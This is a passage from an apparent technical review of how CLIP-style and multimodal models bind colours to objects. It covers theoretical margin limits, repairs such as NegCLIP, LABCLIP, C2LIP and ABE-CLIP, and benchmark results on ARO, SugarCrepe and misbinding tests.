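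Lo compared this ceiling with the actual distances in 18 text encoders, using 675 combinations of two objects and two colours. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the average δ was 0.112 and the average ceiling 0.936, but the captions were 0.237 apart, or 25% of the ceiling. Across all the encoders, the figure ranged from 25% to 35%. NegCLIP, whose training included swapped captions, had the highest. The base version of SigLIP 2 reached 32%.

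Current models could therefore put correct and swapped captions about three or four times as far apart without moving either one further from the anchor. The percentages depend on the anchor, however. Lo's anchor leaves out the pairing and is also phrased differently from the captions, and both differences increase δ. With an anchor exactly halfway between the two captions, the same distance of 0.237 would be almost 100% of the ceiling. Lo used only one anchor template, so it isn't clear how much the percentages would change with another.

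The distance between two captions also limits the margin on an ordinary benchmark. Lo measured it for 4,757 SugarCrepe items in 14 models. The averages were:

| Change to the caption | Distance between captions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped | 0.266 | 64.9 |
| Attributes swapped | 0.305 | 68.4 |
| Relation replaced | 0.339 | 70.1 |
| Attribute replaced | 0.410 | 82.8 |
| Object replaced | 0.490 | 92.9 |

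Accuracy rises with the distance between captions (correlation 0.99 across the five rows). That fits the ceiling, but distance may not be the cause. Replacing a word also adds a concept that the picture lacks, which makes an item easier for a model that ignores which attribute belongs to which object. Across the 14 models, average distance had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.07). Moving captions apart helps only if the image embedding lies in the right direction to distinguish them.

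### Descriptions inside descriptions

Captions can also nest one description inside another. In "a man holding a red cup beside a woman holding a blue cup", each colour belongs to a cup and each cup to a person. Lo studied a product code for nested descriptions with *b* parts, each of which has *b* parts of its own, and so on for *D* levels. At each level, the code multiplies every part by a vector that marks its role, adds the results and rescales the sum to length one.

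Swapping two of the smallest parts changes the embedding less and less as the nesting deepens, because each level averages the changed part with the others. In the ideal case where unrelated vectors are exactly at right angles, the margin is

$$M = 2\,b^{-D}.$$

With two parts per level, the margin is 1 at one level, 0.5 at two and 0.25 at three. In a real embedding with *N* entries, unrelated vectors overlap slightly, by about 1/√*N*, and the margin eventually becomes too small to distinguish from this noise. For 512 entries, the margin equals the overlap at a depth of about 5.5 levels. If a swap counts as detectable only when its margin is at least ten times the overlap, the limit is two levels. Each extra level requires four times as many entries.

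If the code uses the same role vectors at every level, the first part of the first part and the second part of the second part both get a marker of all ones, so swapping them leaves the embedding almost unchanged, however many entries it has. Using new role vectors at each level avoids this.

Lo proved the formula for the ideal case, but the version for a finite number of entries has a gap. It requires that a few entries never dominate the vectors as they pass up through the levels. Lo proved that this holds on average, but not with the high probability that the theorem needs. Simulations with up to ten levels agree with the formula.

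Even if the argument included that step, the limit would apply only to codes built in this recursive way. A different encoder could learn a separate embedding for each caption in any finite list of nested captions. Lo hasn't yet measured how the margin changes with depth in CLIP or any other trained text encoder.

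## Repairs that keep one vector per image and caption

Searching pictures with CLIP is fast because an image's embedding doesn't depend on the query, so a search service can embed all its pictures once and store the vectors. For each query, it embeds only the caption and finds the stored vectors that have the highest dot product with it. Any repair that keeps one vector per image and caption preserves this speed. The service can keep using its stored vectors if the repair changes only the text vector, but it has to embed every picture again if the repair changes the image encoder.

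### Training on exchanged words

NegCLIP, which only partly fixed binding on the coloured digits, alters both encoders. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took OpenAI's ViT-B/32, with its 151 million parameters, and continued training it on COCO with two additions to each batch:

- For each caption, a program exchanges two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" may become "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water".
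- For each image, the batch also includes one of the three images closest to it in CLIP's own embedding space, along with that image's caption and a swapped version of it.

Accuracy on ARO's attribute swaps rose from 62% to 71%. It rose more, from 63% to 81%, on ARO's relation items, which swap two objects, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) also reports smaller gains on attributes than on relations, for both its own fine-tuning method and an earlier one.

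The results for individual relations suggest that NegCLIP may have learned, in part, to prefer ordinary sentences. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 99% on "wearing", where swapping the objects usually produces nonsense. On "to the left of" and "to the right of", where both orders usually make sense, accuracy stayed at about 50%, and on "behind" it fell from 56% to 29%. A model that had learned to compare the order of the objects with the picture should have improved on these relations too, although COCO's captions may also give NegCLIP little practice with left and right. A preference for ordinary sentences probably doesn't explain all of NegCLIP's gains, because its training also raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps from 62% to 75%, and SugarCrepe removes most captions that can be recognised as wrong from the text alone.

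### One matrix between frozen encoders

If CLIP's two embeddings already contain the pairing of colours and objects, retraining the encoders should be unnecessary. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this with LABCLIP (Linear Attribute Binding CLIP), which leaves both encoders frozen and multiplies the text embedding by a square matrix *A* before taking the dot product:

$$s(x, y) = x\cdot(Ay)$$

The matrix *A* starts as the identity, so the initial score is the same as CLIP's. Training adjusts *A* with the usual contrastive loss, on batches that contain a swapped version of every caption. For ViT-B/32, *A* has 512 × 512 entries, or about 262,000, compared with the 151 million parameters that NegCLIP adjusts. The encoders process each image and caption only once, before training starts, and LABCLIP trained more than 100 times faster than NegCLIP on CLEVR. A search service can keep its stored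 image vectors and multiply each query's vector by *A*.

With the matrix in place, the average binding margin of a scene and its swap becomes

$$\frac{(x-x')\cdot A(y-y')}{2}.$$

*A* can raise this margin by turning the caption difference towards the image difference. With the lengths of 0.3 from the earlier example, raising the cosine between them from 0.1 to 0.7 would increase the margin from 0.004 to about 0.03. But no matrix could create a margin if either encoder produced the same vector for both pairings.

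The table shows how often each model scored the correct caption higher than the swapped one on rendered test scenes. These results are for ViT-L/14, where *A* has about 590,000 entries and the encoders have 428 million parameters.

| Scenes | CLIP | LABCLIP | Both encoders fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.53 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

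This result strongly supports the view that CLIP's two embeddings contain the pairing but are misaligned. A linear map can't add information that an embedding lacks, so both embeddings must have contained the pairing. The result also fits the finding that image and text probes use different directions, which *A* brings closer together. It contradicts Kang and colleagues' claim that no projection of CLIP's embeddings could fix the problem, at least for pairings that occur in the training scenes.

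With the matrix *A*, ViT-L/14's accuracy at picking the right caption from all those in PUG:SPARE rose from 6% to 90%. Mispaired colours alone can't explain a score as low as 6%, so *A* must also have corrected many other mismatches between images and captions.

Koishigarina and colleagues also trained *A* without adding swapped captions, and accuracy was still 0.95 on CLEVR and 0.90 on PUG:SPARE. Ordinary batches contain swaps by chance when the data is this uniform. CLEVR's training scenes cover only about 154 combinations of two objects, so a batch of 154 scenes includes, on average, about one example of each.

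### Results on photographs

Swaps rarely occur by chance in natural images, so the added captions matter more. Koishigarina and colleagues made them with NegCLIP's method of shuffling nouns and adjectives. They trained one version of LABCLIP on COCO and another on CC3M, the Conceptual Captions set of three million web images. All the models below use ViT-B/32, and the SugarCrepe column combines swapped attributes with swapped objects.

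| Model | Training data for the repair | ARO attributes | SugarCrepe swaps | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| NegCLIP | COCO | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| LABCLIP | COCO | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| LABCLIP | CC3M | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

When trained on COCO, the matrix achieves six of NegCLIP's eight-point gain on ARO and twelve of its thirteen-point gain on SugarCrepe. So most of NegCLIP's gain on these tests doesn't require changing the encoders.

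When trained without swapped captions, LABCLIP scored 0.64 on ARO's attributes and 0.69 on SugarCrepe's swaps. The swapped captions therefore account for nearly all of the gain on ARO but less than half of the gain on SugarCrepe. The rest comes from ordinary training on image-caption pairs.

These gains are weaker evidence of binding than the ones on rendered scenes, because *A* can also learn to score captions without using the image. CLIP's image embeddings all lie in a narrow cone, so they share a large component. The dot product of that component with *Ay* is the same for every image, and training can use it to lower the scores of captions that sound wrong. Many of the shuffled captions sound wrong. For example, "a man with a red helmet on a small moped on a dirt road" becomes "a dirt with a small road on a red moped on a helmet man". This shortcut doesn't help on CLEVR, because "blue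 cube and red sphere" is the correct caption for some scenes and the swapped caption for others.

A single matrix may also leave some of the available information unused. *Flow-CLIP* (2026) keeps the encoders frozen too, but adds an image-dependent correction to the score. When both methods were trained on CC3M, it did better than LABCLIP on ARO's attributes and SugarCrepe's attribute swaps, but worse on object swaps. Such a correction probably makes search harder, because one fixed query vector would no longer be enough.

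LABCLIP's gains come with lower accuracy on pictures of single objects. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by ten points for the version trained on COCO and five for the one trained on CC3M, though Koishigarina and colleagues call the loss slight. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it fell from 0.90 to 0.86 and 0.89, respectively. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that training *A* on binding makes it worse at telling objects apart in general. COCO's narrow range of subjects may also contribute, which would explain why training on CC3M lowers accuracy less.

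The image embeddings are no worse, and a linear classifier trained on them still reaches 0.75 on ImageNet. A search service could therefore apply *A* only to queries that describe several objects and use CLIP's original text vector for single labels. With NegCLIP, the service would have to store two vectors for every picture to do this. NegCLIP's drop in ImageNet accuracy may also be larger than the table shows. *No Hard Negatives Required* reports a drop of nearly eight points, from 63.3% to 55.7%.

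### Pairings that never occurred in training

The main objection to these repairs is that they may teach CLIP individual pairings, such as red with cube, rather than a general way to bind colours to objects. LABCLIP's results support this objection. Koishigarina and colleagues trained it on the two-object scenes of *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, whose training images leave out some kinds of object. On the held-out kinds, LABCLIP was right 1.29% of the time, compared with 0.25% for fine-tuned CLIP. When they reshuffled the scenes so that every kind of object appeared in training, LABCLIP reached 94.3%.

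This may be because the remainders that hold the pairing in CLIP's embeddings are irregular. If training includes red cubes, *A* can learn to match the text remainder for "red cube" with the image remainder. The embeddings have 768 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room to do this separately for each of the 24 combinations. But learning 23 of them this way wouldn't help *A* match the last one.

A score of 1.29% is far below chance, so the model nearly always ranks another option above a held-out pairing. This may be because held-out pairings can still appear in the swapped training captions, where they are always wrong. The model would then learn to reject the phrase "yellow cylinder" regardless of the image.

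*CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, presented by Peng, Uselis and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examined the problem more broadly. Three of the five researchers also worked on LABCLIP. The team divided synthetic test scenes into those whose pairings had all occurred in training, those with some new pairings and those with only new ones. Accuracy fell steadily from the first group to the last across nine versions of CLIP's encoders.

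They then looked for familiar pairings in benchmarks of natural images, using COCO as a stand-in for the data used to train such repairs. In ARO's attribute items, 79.8% of the correct captions overlapped with pairings in COCO, but only 41.8% of the swapped captions did. This is expected, because an open door is more likely to appear in COCO's captions than an open cat.

This difference is large enough to matter. Suppose a model ignores the image, chooses whichever caption overlaps with COCO, and guesses when both do or neither does. If the percentages are shares of captions, its accuracy is

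$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.798 - 0.418}{2} = 0.69.$$

LABCLIP scores 0.69 on these items and NegCLIP scores 0.71, compared with 0.63 for CLIP before any repair. The close match doesn't prove that either repaired model follows such a rule, but a model could reach their scores without binding anything.

To remove the shortcut, Peng and colleagues kept only the items in which all the pairings overlap with COCO or none do, which changed the ranking of the models. But only 1.2% of the items, about 345, have no overlap, so a score on them has a margin of error of around five points. Accuracy was also lower on unfamiliar pairings than on familiar ones in two other benchmarks, BiVLC and VisMin, though those results were noisier.

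These findings weaken Koishigarina and colleagues' argument that LABCLIP's gains must come from better binding rather than from the similarity between COCO and the benchmarks. Their evidence was that the version trained on CC3M improved as well. But open doors are more common than open cats in web captions too, so CC3M probably offers much the same shortcut. *ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also describes the gains from NegCLIP and LABCLIP as brittle on unseen combinations.

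The results on rendered scenes don't have this weakness, because there the swapped captions are as familiar as the correct ones. LABCLIP still chose the correct caption at least 94% of the time, so it does bind colours to objects when both pairings appear in its training data. On the web, however, there are too many possible pairings to cover with examples. Encoders that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch did learn to bind objects that weren't in their training data, but a matrix added to CLIP has to work with CLIP's existing, irregular code.

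### Better captions and synthetic images

Fine-tuning on swapped captions can also teach a model to reject any caption with unusual wording, including true ones. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) argues that benchmarks made only of wrong captions have overstated the gains from this kind of training. A hard positive is a reworded caption that is still true, so a model should score it highly.

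SugarCrepe++ contains such captions, and *No Hard Negatives Required* used it to compare many repairs. Except in the ImageNet column, the figures below are percentages for swapped attributes. In the "captions only" test, the model compares captions with each other instead of with an image. C2LIP is the paper's own repair.

| Model | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++, with image | SugarCrepe++, captions only | ImageNet |
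|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP B/16, no repair | 71.5 | 56.3 | 46.4 | 76.1 |
| CE-CLIP | 77.0 | 32.3 | 36.3 | 40.4 |
| NegCLIP | 75.4 | 55.0 | 50.3 | 55.7 |
| TripletCLIP | 69.7 | 44.4 | 38.1 | 45.9 |
| CLIC | 74.0 | 62.2 | 31.2 | 66.6 |
| C2LIP | 78.8 | 66.2 | 59.8 | 73.5 |

CE-CLIP, another model fine-tuned on altered COCO captions, shows the problem most clearly. It scores 77.0% on SugarCrepe but does no better than chance, about 33%, on SugarCrepe++ with images. NegCLIP does much better on SugarCrepe++.

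TripletCLIP adds synthetic images. A language model writes a wrong caption, and an image generator makes a picture to fit it. In principle this should counter the shortcut, because every wrong caption is now right for some picture, so a model can't reject it for its wording alone. But TripletCLIP does worse than NegCLIP in every column. One possible reason is that image generators also mix up colours and objects, so some of the new pictures don't match their captions.

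*VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) points out that generated images often differ from the originals in far more than the intended detail. It instead takes its pairs from training data for image-editing models, where a written instruction describes how to change one picture into the other, and combines them with long captions. These pairs should give a model fewer irrelevant differences to rely on.

CLIC, the method introduced in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, makes its hard negatives from real photographs. It places two unrelated pictures side by side, joins their detailed captions and swaps words between the two halves to make one wrong caption. It also makes four correct captions for the same double picture, some with the halves in a different order, to train the model to accept new wording. Any two photographs in a collection can be paired, so the supply of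 two-part scenes is nearly endless. CLIC's 62.2% on SugarCrepe++ is the best in the table among methods that use hard negatives. Its score on captions alone is much worse, at 31.2%, which suggests that its text encoder still places many swapped captions too close to correct ones.

C2LIP fine-tunes SigLIP on richer captions and short phrases, without hard negatives. A parser extracts the phrases from machine-written captions for CC3M. The text encoder processes the whole caption, and C2LIP pools the encoder's outputs for the words of each phrase into one vector. Training matches the image embedding with all of its phrases. Another loss uses each phrase to select the relevant image patches and matches the phrase with them. C2LIP drops this step after training, so search works exactly as with SigLIP.

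*No Hard Negatives Required* argues that the patch step matters because binding is lost when the encoder pools its patches into one vector. Its own results support this only weakly. On SugarCrepe's attribute swaps, the patch step added just 0.3 points to the accuracy the model had already reached with the short phrases.

C2LIP starts from a stronger model than NegCLIP does, so comparing their gains is fairer than comparing their final scores. On all of SugarCrepe++'s swaps with images, C2LIP improved on SigLIP by 7.2 points, from 48.0% to 55.2%, and NegCLIP improved on CLIP by 7.7 points, from 45.7% to 53.4%. C2LIP's main advantage is that it lost less on ImageNet, 2.6 points compared with NegCLIP's 7.6. It was also better than SigLIP at finding the right image or caption in COCO and Flickr30k.

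Across a wider range of tests, these repairs bring modest gains. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) averaged scores over 16 benchmarks and found that the best models fine-tuned on COCO scored 56% to 58%, compared with 52% for CLIP. Those benchmarks cover much more than attributes. Several of them, including ARO and SugarCrepe, take their images from COCO or Visual Genome, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar pictures.

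## Models that compare words with image regions or generate an answer

The repairs that keep one vector per image all summarise the image before using the caption. A network that processes the image and caption together can use the word "lemon" to choose which part of the image to check for a colour, so it doesn't have to store every pairing of colour and object in a single vector.

### How a word selects part of a picture

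Many such networks use cross-attention. The image encoder keeps a separate vector $v_j$ for each patch of the picture. The network scores every patch against a word in the caption, and if patch *j* has the score $s_j$, it adds this weighted average to the word's own vector:

$$\sum_j \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}\,v_j$$

Suppose a picture has two patches, a yellow lemon and a purple eggplant, and their scores against the word "lemon" are 3 and 0. The weights are then 0.95 and 0.05, so the colour information added to the word's vector is mostly yellow. In the toy model of the purple lemon, by contrast, the picture contributed equal amounts of yellow and purple whichever fruit the caption named.

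Cross-attention makes it easier to bind each colour to the right object, but it works only if the patch vectors represent the two objects separately and the network has learned to give the lemon's patches high scores.

### The lemon test on other models

Yamada and colleagues also gave their fruit and vegetable pictures to BLIP, BLIP-2 and OFA, which combine images and text more closely than CLIP does. BLIP and BLIP-2 each learn from three losses, and each loss provides a different way to answer:

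- The contrastive loss is like CLIP's and compares separate embeddings of the image and the text.
- The matching loss trains the network to judge whether a caption belongs to an image, after cross-attention has combined the two.
- The captioning loss trains the network to predict each word of a caption from the image and the words before it.

One version of BLIP-2 passes its image information to FlanT5, a large language model. OFA learns all its tasks by predicting the next word and has no contrastive loss.

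| Model | Named object's colour | Other object's colour | CAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.011 | 0.932 | 0.961 |
| BLIP, contrastive | 0.086 | 0.879 | 0.896 |
| BLIP, matching | 0.123 | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| BLIP, captioning | 0.438 | 0.471 | 0.516 |
| BLIP-2, contrastive | 0.138 | 0.840 | 0.851 |
| BLIP-2, matching | 0.330 | 0.627 | 0.648 |
| BLIP-2, captioning | 0.359 | 0.558 | 0.599 |
| BLIP-2 with FlanT5 | 0.604 | 0.377 | 0.386 |
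| OFA | 0.855 | 0.078 | 0.111 |

The comparisons within BLIP and BLIP-2 are the most informative, because each model's three outputs come from the same training. In both models, CAB is highest for the contrastive output and lowest for captioning. Yamada and colleagues suggest that cross-attention explains why matching does better than contrastive scoring. But BLIP's matching output still gave the other object's colour 84% of the time, so cross-attention alone did little to prevent the error in that model.

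The matching output helped more on Winoground, where chance for the group score is 16.7%. BLIP's group score rose from 8.0% with contrastive scoring to 20.6% with matching, and BLIP-2's rose from 8.5% to 23.5%.

A rough calculation suggests why captioning may teach binding better than the other two losses. Suppose a picture has the caption "a red car and a blue truck". After the words "a red", a model that represents only which concepts are present must split its probability evenly between "car" and "truck", which adds log 2, or 0.69, to the loss on that word. This happens with every caption that gives two objects different attributes, even if the data contains no caption with those attributes swapped. A contrastive or matching loss penalises the model for not representing which attribute belongs to which object only when a wrong caption contains the same concepts as the right one.

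Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret because the models differ in size and training data as well as in their losses. BLIP-2 with FlanT5 also includes a language model trained on a lot of text about lemons. OFA is the only model in the table without a contrastive loss, so we can't conclude from its low score that the contrastive loss causes the bias.

Yamada and colleagues report these scores only for fruit in natural colours. A model that ignored the picture and called every lemon yellow would have a CAB score near zero. Models of this kind can sometimes guess an object's colour without seeing it. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) asked three language models with image input about the colours of objects in photographs. Each question had three options, and one of the wrong options was the colour of another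 object in the scene. When a plain grey image replaced the photograph, the models were right 34% to 56% of the time, where chance is 33%. The photograph raised accuracy by 18 to 39 percentage points.

Typical colours can't fully explain the results for BLIP-2 with FlanT5, however. A language model could probably name a lemon's colour without any picture, yet this one gave the other object's colour 38% of the time. The picture must have made the wrong answer more likely.

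### Adding a Transformer to CLIP

Yamada and colleagues kept CLIP's encoders and put a small Transformer on top of them. The Transformer processes the outputs of both encoders together and chooses among 3,129 answers. They trained it on VQA-v2, the set of questions about everyday photographs, once with the encoders frozen and once with them training too. Then they repeated the fruit and vegetable tests.

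| Model | Natural: named object's colour | Natural: other object's colour | CAB | Unnatural: named object's colour | Unnatural: other object's colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 0.011 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 0.436 | 0.517 |
| With Transformer, CLIP frozen | 0.352 | 0.094 | 0.371 | 0.216 | 0.077 |
| With Transformer, CLIP trained too | 0.328 | 0.168 | 0.420 | 0.216 | 0.132 |

The added Transformer greatly reduced CAB on natural colours. But on unnatural colours, such as red lemons, accuracy fell from 0.436 to 0.216, when it should have risen if the model had learned to find the lemon and identify its colour. With CLIP frozen, 71% of the answers on unnatural colours were colours that neither object had. Yamada and colleagues conclude that the Transformer learned which colours objects usually have instead of learning to bind colours to objects.

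Typical colours are probably only part of the explanation. A model that relied on them should do very well on natural colours, but this one was right only 35% of the time and named a colour from neither object in more than half of its answers. It seems to have done badly on the composite pictures in general. There could be a weak sign of binding in the results for unnatural colours, because when the model named one of the two, it chose the right one 74% of the time (0.216 out of 0.293), compared with 46% for CLIP alone.

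A different variant, which combined CLIP's image encoder with text embeddings from the language model BERT, gives better evidence. It was trained on 9.18 million image-text pairs before it was trained on VQA-v2. On unnatural colours, it gave the right colour 57.4% of the time and the other object's colour 10.5% of the time. Without the earlier training, the same design gave the right colour 30.8% of the time and the other object's colour 16.5% of the time. More training on image-text pairs therefore seems to matter at least as much as the extra layers.

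### Scoring the full grid of words and patches

Kang and colleagues, who had argued that no single-vector model could bind attributes, built a scorer that keeps CLIP's encoders frozen but uses more of their output. For CLIP ViT-B/16 it works as follows:

1. Keep the vector for each of the picture's 196 patches and the overall image embedding, which makes 197 vectors, along with the vectors for up to 30 words and word fragments of the caption.
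2. Compute the cosine of every text vector with every image vector, which gives a grid of 30 by 197 numbers.
3. Replace the rows for words such as "above" or "left of", which match no particular patch, with a fixed random row for each word.
4. Pass the grid to a small convolutional network, which turns it into one score.

The grid can show which attribute belongs to which object. If the rows for "red" and "cube" have distinctive values in the same columns, both words describe the same part of the picture. In the swapped caption, the word next to "cube" is "blue", whose distinctive columns lie elsewhere. A convolutional network processes neighbouring rows together, so it can learn this difference. It also has to learn that CLIP's grids look inverted, because words tend to have *low* similarity with the patches that show their objects.

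Kang and colleagues trained one version on synthetic scenes and another on COCO photographs, with about 20,000 samples each. Both training sets included swapped captions. Accuracies are in per cent, and the second row shows the chance accuracy they reported.

| Model | Coloured shapes | Fruit and vegetables | ARO attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 20.2 | 63.1 | 61.8 |
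| NegCLIP | 21.8 | 79.2 | 72.4 |
| Grid scorer, synthetic scenes | 31.0 | 93.6 | 60.9 |
| Grid scorer, COCO | 39.9 | 95.7 | 68.1 |

On coloured shapes, the COCO version of the scorer reached 39.9%, compared with 20.2% for the same CLIP encoder, though it still got most answers wrong. The gain is more impressive because the scorer had trained only on captions naming two objects, while these labels name one. The 95.7% on fruit is less convincing because the fruits' natural colours make the wrong captions implausible. On ARO's photographs, NegCLIP does better than the scorer with only one vector per image, although its training examples resemble ARO's wrong captions.

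The scorer also made CLIP worse at recognising single objects. The COCO version lost three points on Caltech101, a set of everyday object categories, and 24 points on Flowers102, a set of flower species.

The results depend heavily on the design of the scorer. On WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations, the version trained on synthetic scenes scored 62.6%, but only 48.6% without the fixed rows. With a small Transformer in place of the convolutional network, it scored 29.4%, close to the 25% expected by chance. Having the full grid is therefore not enough, because the scorer must also learn to use it from limited training data.

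### ABE-CLIP: adjusting the words before matching

ABE-CLIP (Attribute Binding Enhancement), from Zhang and colleagues, uses a similar grid but requires no training. For each word, it finds the five most similar patches and averages their cosine similarities to the word. It then averages these values over all the words to get the base score.

By itself, this base score could easily miss a swap. In both "a yellow cylinder and a red cube" and its swap, the word "red" can simply find the red patches. The two captions get different scores only to the extent that a word's vector reflects its neighbours in the caption. ABE-CLIP therefore strengthens that influence before matching words with patches:

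1. A parser extracts the pairs of attribute and object, here yellow with cylinder and red with cube.
2. For "cube", the method finds similar nouns in a vocabulary of more than 12,000 concepts. It measures how much their vectors change, on average, when "red" comes before them, and does the same for "yellow".
3. It adds the "red" change to the vector for "cube" and subtracts the "yellow" change. It also adds the vector for "cube" to the vector for "red".
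4. It matches the adjusted words with patches to get a refined score, and adds the absolute difference between the refined and base scores.
5. The final score is 70% this local result and 30% CLIP's ordinary cosine similarity.

Oddly, adding the absolute difference in step 4 restores a caption's base score if the adjustment lowered it, and doubles the increase if the adjustment raised it.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model chose the correct caption over a swapped one. ABC-6K consists of COCO captions with two colours swapped. FG-CLIP is a CLIP-style model trained to match image regions with phrases, and its training data included descriptions rewritten to be wrong.

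| Model (ViT-B/16) | ARO attributes | SugarCrepe attribute swaps | ABC-6K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.9 | 64.9 | 63.2 |
| CLIP with ABE | 67.1 | 64.9 | 66.3 |
| FG-CLIP | 64.7 | 71.0 | 72.3 |
| FG-CLIP with ABE | 84.5 | 82.0 | 85.5 |

The method raised plain CLIP's score by five points on ARO but did not improve it on SugarCrepe. With the larger ViT-L/14, the gains were about one point or less. Zhang and colleagues chose the 30% weight by searching for the best setting on the test datasets, which could account for some of these small gains.

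The gains on FG-CLIP, 11 to 20 points, are far too large for that explanation. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how poorly plain CLIP's patches match words. When they mapped the patches most similar to "strawberry", CLIP failed to pick out the strawberry, while FG-CLIP found some of the right patches. So although the method itself needs no training, it works well only on a model already trained to match patches with phrases. Matching words with patches alone raised FG-CLIP's score by 10.6 points on ARO but only 0.15 on SugarCrepe. Adjusting the words then added 7.1 points on ARO and 5.7 on SugarCrepe.

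### What closer comparison costs in search

With either grid method, a search service can still run the image encoder once per picture, but it has to store 197 vectors per picture instead of one. At 512 numbers per vector and four bytes per number, a million pictures take up about 400 gigabytes instead of 2. Comparing one picture with a 30-token query requires 5,910 cosine similarities instead of one. Kang and colleagues' method then also runs its small network.

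BLIP's matching output and models that generate answers need even more computation, because a large part of the network has to process each query together with each picture. Searching a million pictures means running that part a million times.

One compromise is to let CLIP choose a shortlist and use a slower model to reorder it. CLIP's binding failure does little harm to the shortlist, because its usual mistake is to rank a picture with the colours swapped about as high as the right one, and a long enough list should include both. Reordering seems to have little effect on ordinary searches, where binding seldom matters. With ABE, the right COCO photograph came first in 33.3% of searches, compared with 33.0% for CLIP alone.

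### Whether language models with image input inherit the fault

Chat models that accept images often start from a CLIP or SigLIP image encoder. A small connecting network converts the patch vectors into a form the language model can process alongside words. The language model therefore doesn't depend on CLIP's single image embedding or on that embedding's cosine similarity to a caption's embedding, but it inherits any mixing of objects already present in the patch vectors. Chodavarapu points out that these designs have no part made for binding, so the language model's attention layers have to do it.

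In 2024, Campbell and colleagues found clear signs of binding errors in the leading models of the time. Besides the search for a red sphere, they asked the same four chat models to list every object in scenes of 8 to 15 coloured shapes. They counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, which are sets of three objects whose shared features could lead a model to report an object that isn't there. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could lead it to report a yellow X. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets, as expected if they were recombining colours and shapes.

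Those models are now old, and errors in a long list can have many causes. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that traces each wrong colour to a possible source. Its 524 photographs show groups of three to six objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars. The 9,580 questions ask for the colour of the leftmost car, the position of the red car, the colour of the car next to the red one, or whether the middle car is red.

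They count a wrong answer as misbinding if it matches another object in the group, and report misbindings as a share of all questions. They also report the share of misbindings that match an immediate neighbour. In a further test, they crop each picture to the object in question, with a 15% margin, and ask for its colour directly. The last two columns compare misbinding on the 4,261 questions used in this test. All figures in the table are percentages.

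| Model | Accuracy | Misbinding | From a neighbour | Misbinding, full picture | Misbinding, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4 | 34.0 | 78.7 | 34.3 | 15.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2 | 19.0 | 80.5 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3 | 18.6 | 77.0 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7 | 14.0 | 84.7 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9 | 13.7 | 82.7 | 14.6 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5 | 9.3 | 84.6 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
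| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1 | 5.8 | 78.4 | 7.2 | 9.0 |

The five open models had an average misbinding rate of 19.84%, and the two commercial models averaged 7.55%. LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's image encoder, had the highest rate, but it is also one of the oldest models tested, so the encoder may not be the reason.

Xu and colleagues emphasise that about 81% of misbindings match a neighbour, which they interpret as competition between adjacent objects. If mix-ups were random, about 60% would still match a neighbour on average across the benchmark's groups, and two thirds would in a row of three objects. A model that miscounts and reads the colour of the fourth car instead of the third would also produce errors of this kind, even though it pairs that colour with the car it belongs to.

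In the cropped pictures, little of any neighbouring object remains, yet 9% to 16% of the answers still count as misbinding. Some crops include part of another object, but in many cases the model may have misread the colour as one that happened to appear elsewhere in the group. For the four models with the lowest misbinding rates, cropping changed the rate by less than two points. Much of their measured misbinding may therefore be unrelated to binding, although cropping could also cause new errors by changing the scale. For LLaVA-1.5 and MiniCPM-V, the rate fell by about half, which is good evidence that the other objects had been causing errors.

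Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, used much more crowded scenes, where each target is surrounded by an average of 48 other objects of the same kind. A question might be about "the blue handled bottle placed on the topmost shelf". On real photographs, the best model, GPT-5, answered 52.8% of questions about attributes correctly, compared with 89.3% for people. Always choosing the most common answer would score 34.3%.

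Finding the target is a large part of the difficulty, since marking it in the picture raised accuracy by about 15.5 points on average. But 13 open models averaged only 48% to 49% even when the picture was cropped around the target, leaving fewer similar objects in view. GPT-5 scored 32.0% with minimal reasoning, 21 points lower than with medium reasoning, so some errors disappear when a model reasons for longer. Neither this test nor Xu and colleagues' covers the strongest models of late 2026.

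Examining objects one at a time may help. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B on scenes of coloured letters. When the model searched for a green T, its attention went mainly to wrong letters that shared one feature with it, such as a green L or a red T. They then fine-tuned one copy to answer directly and another to list each letter's coordinates, shape and colour before answering.

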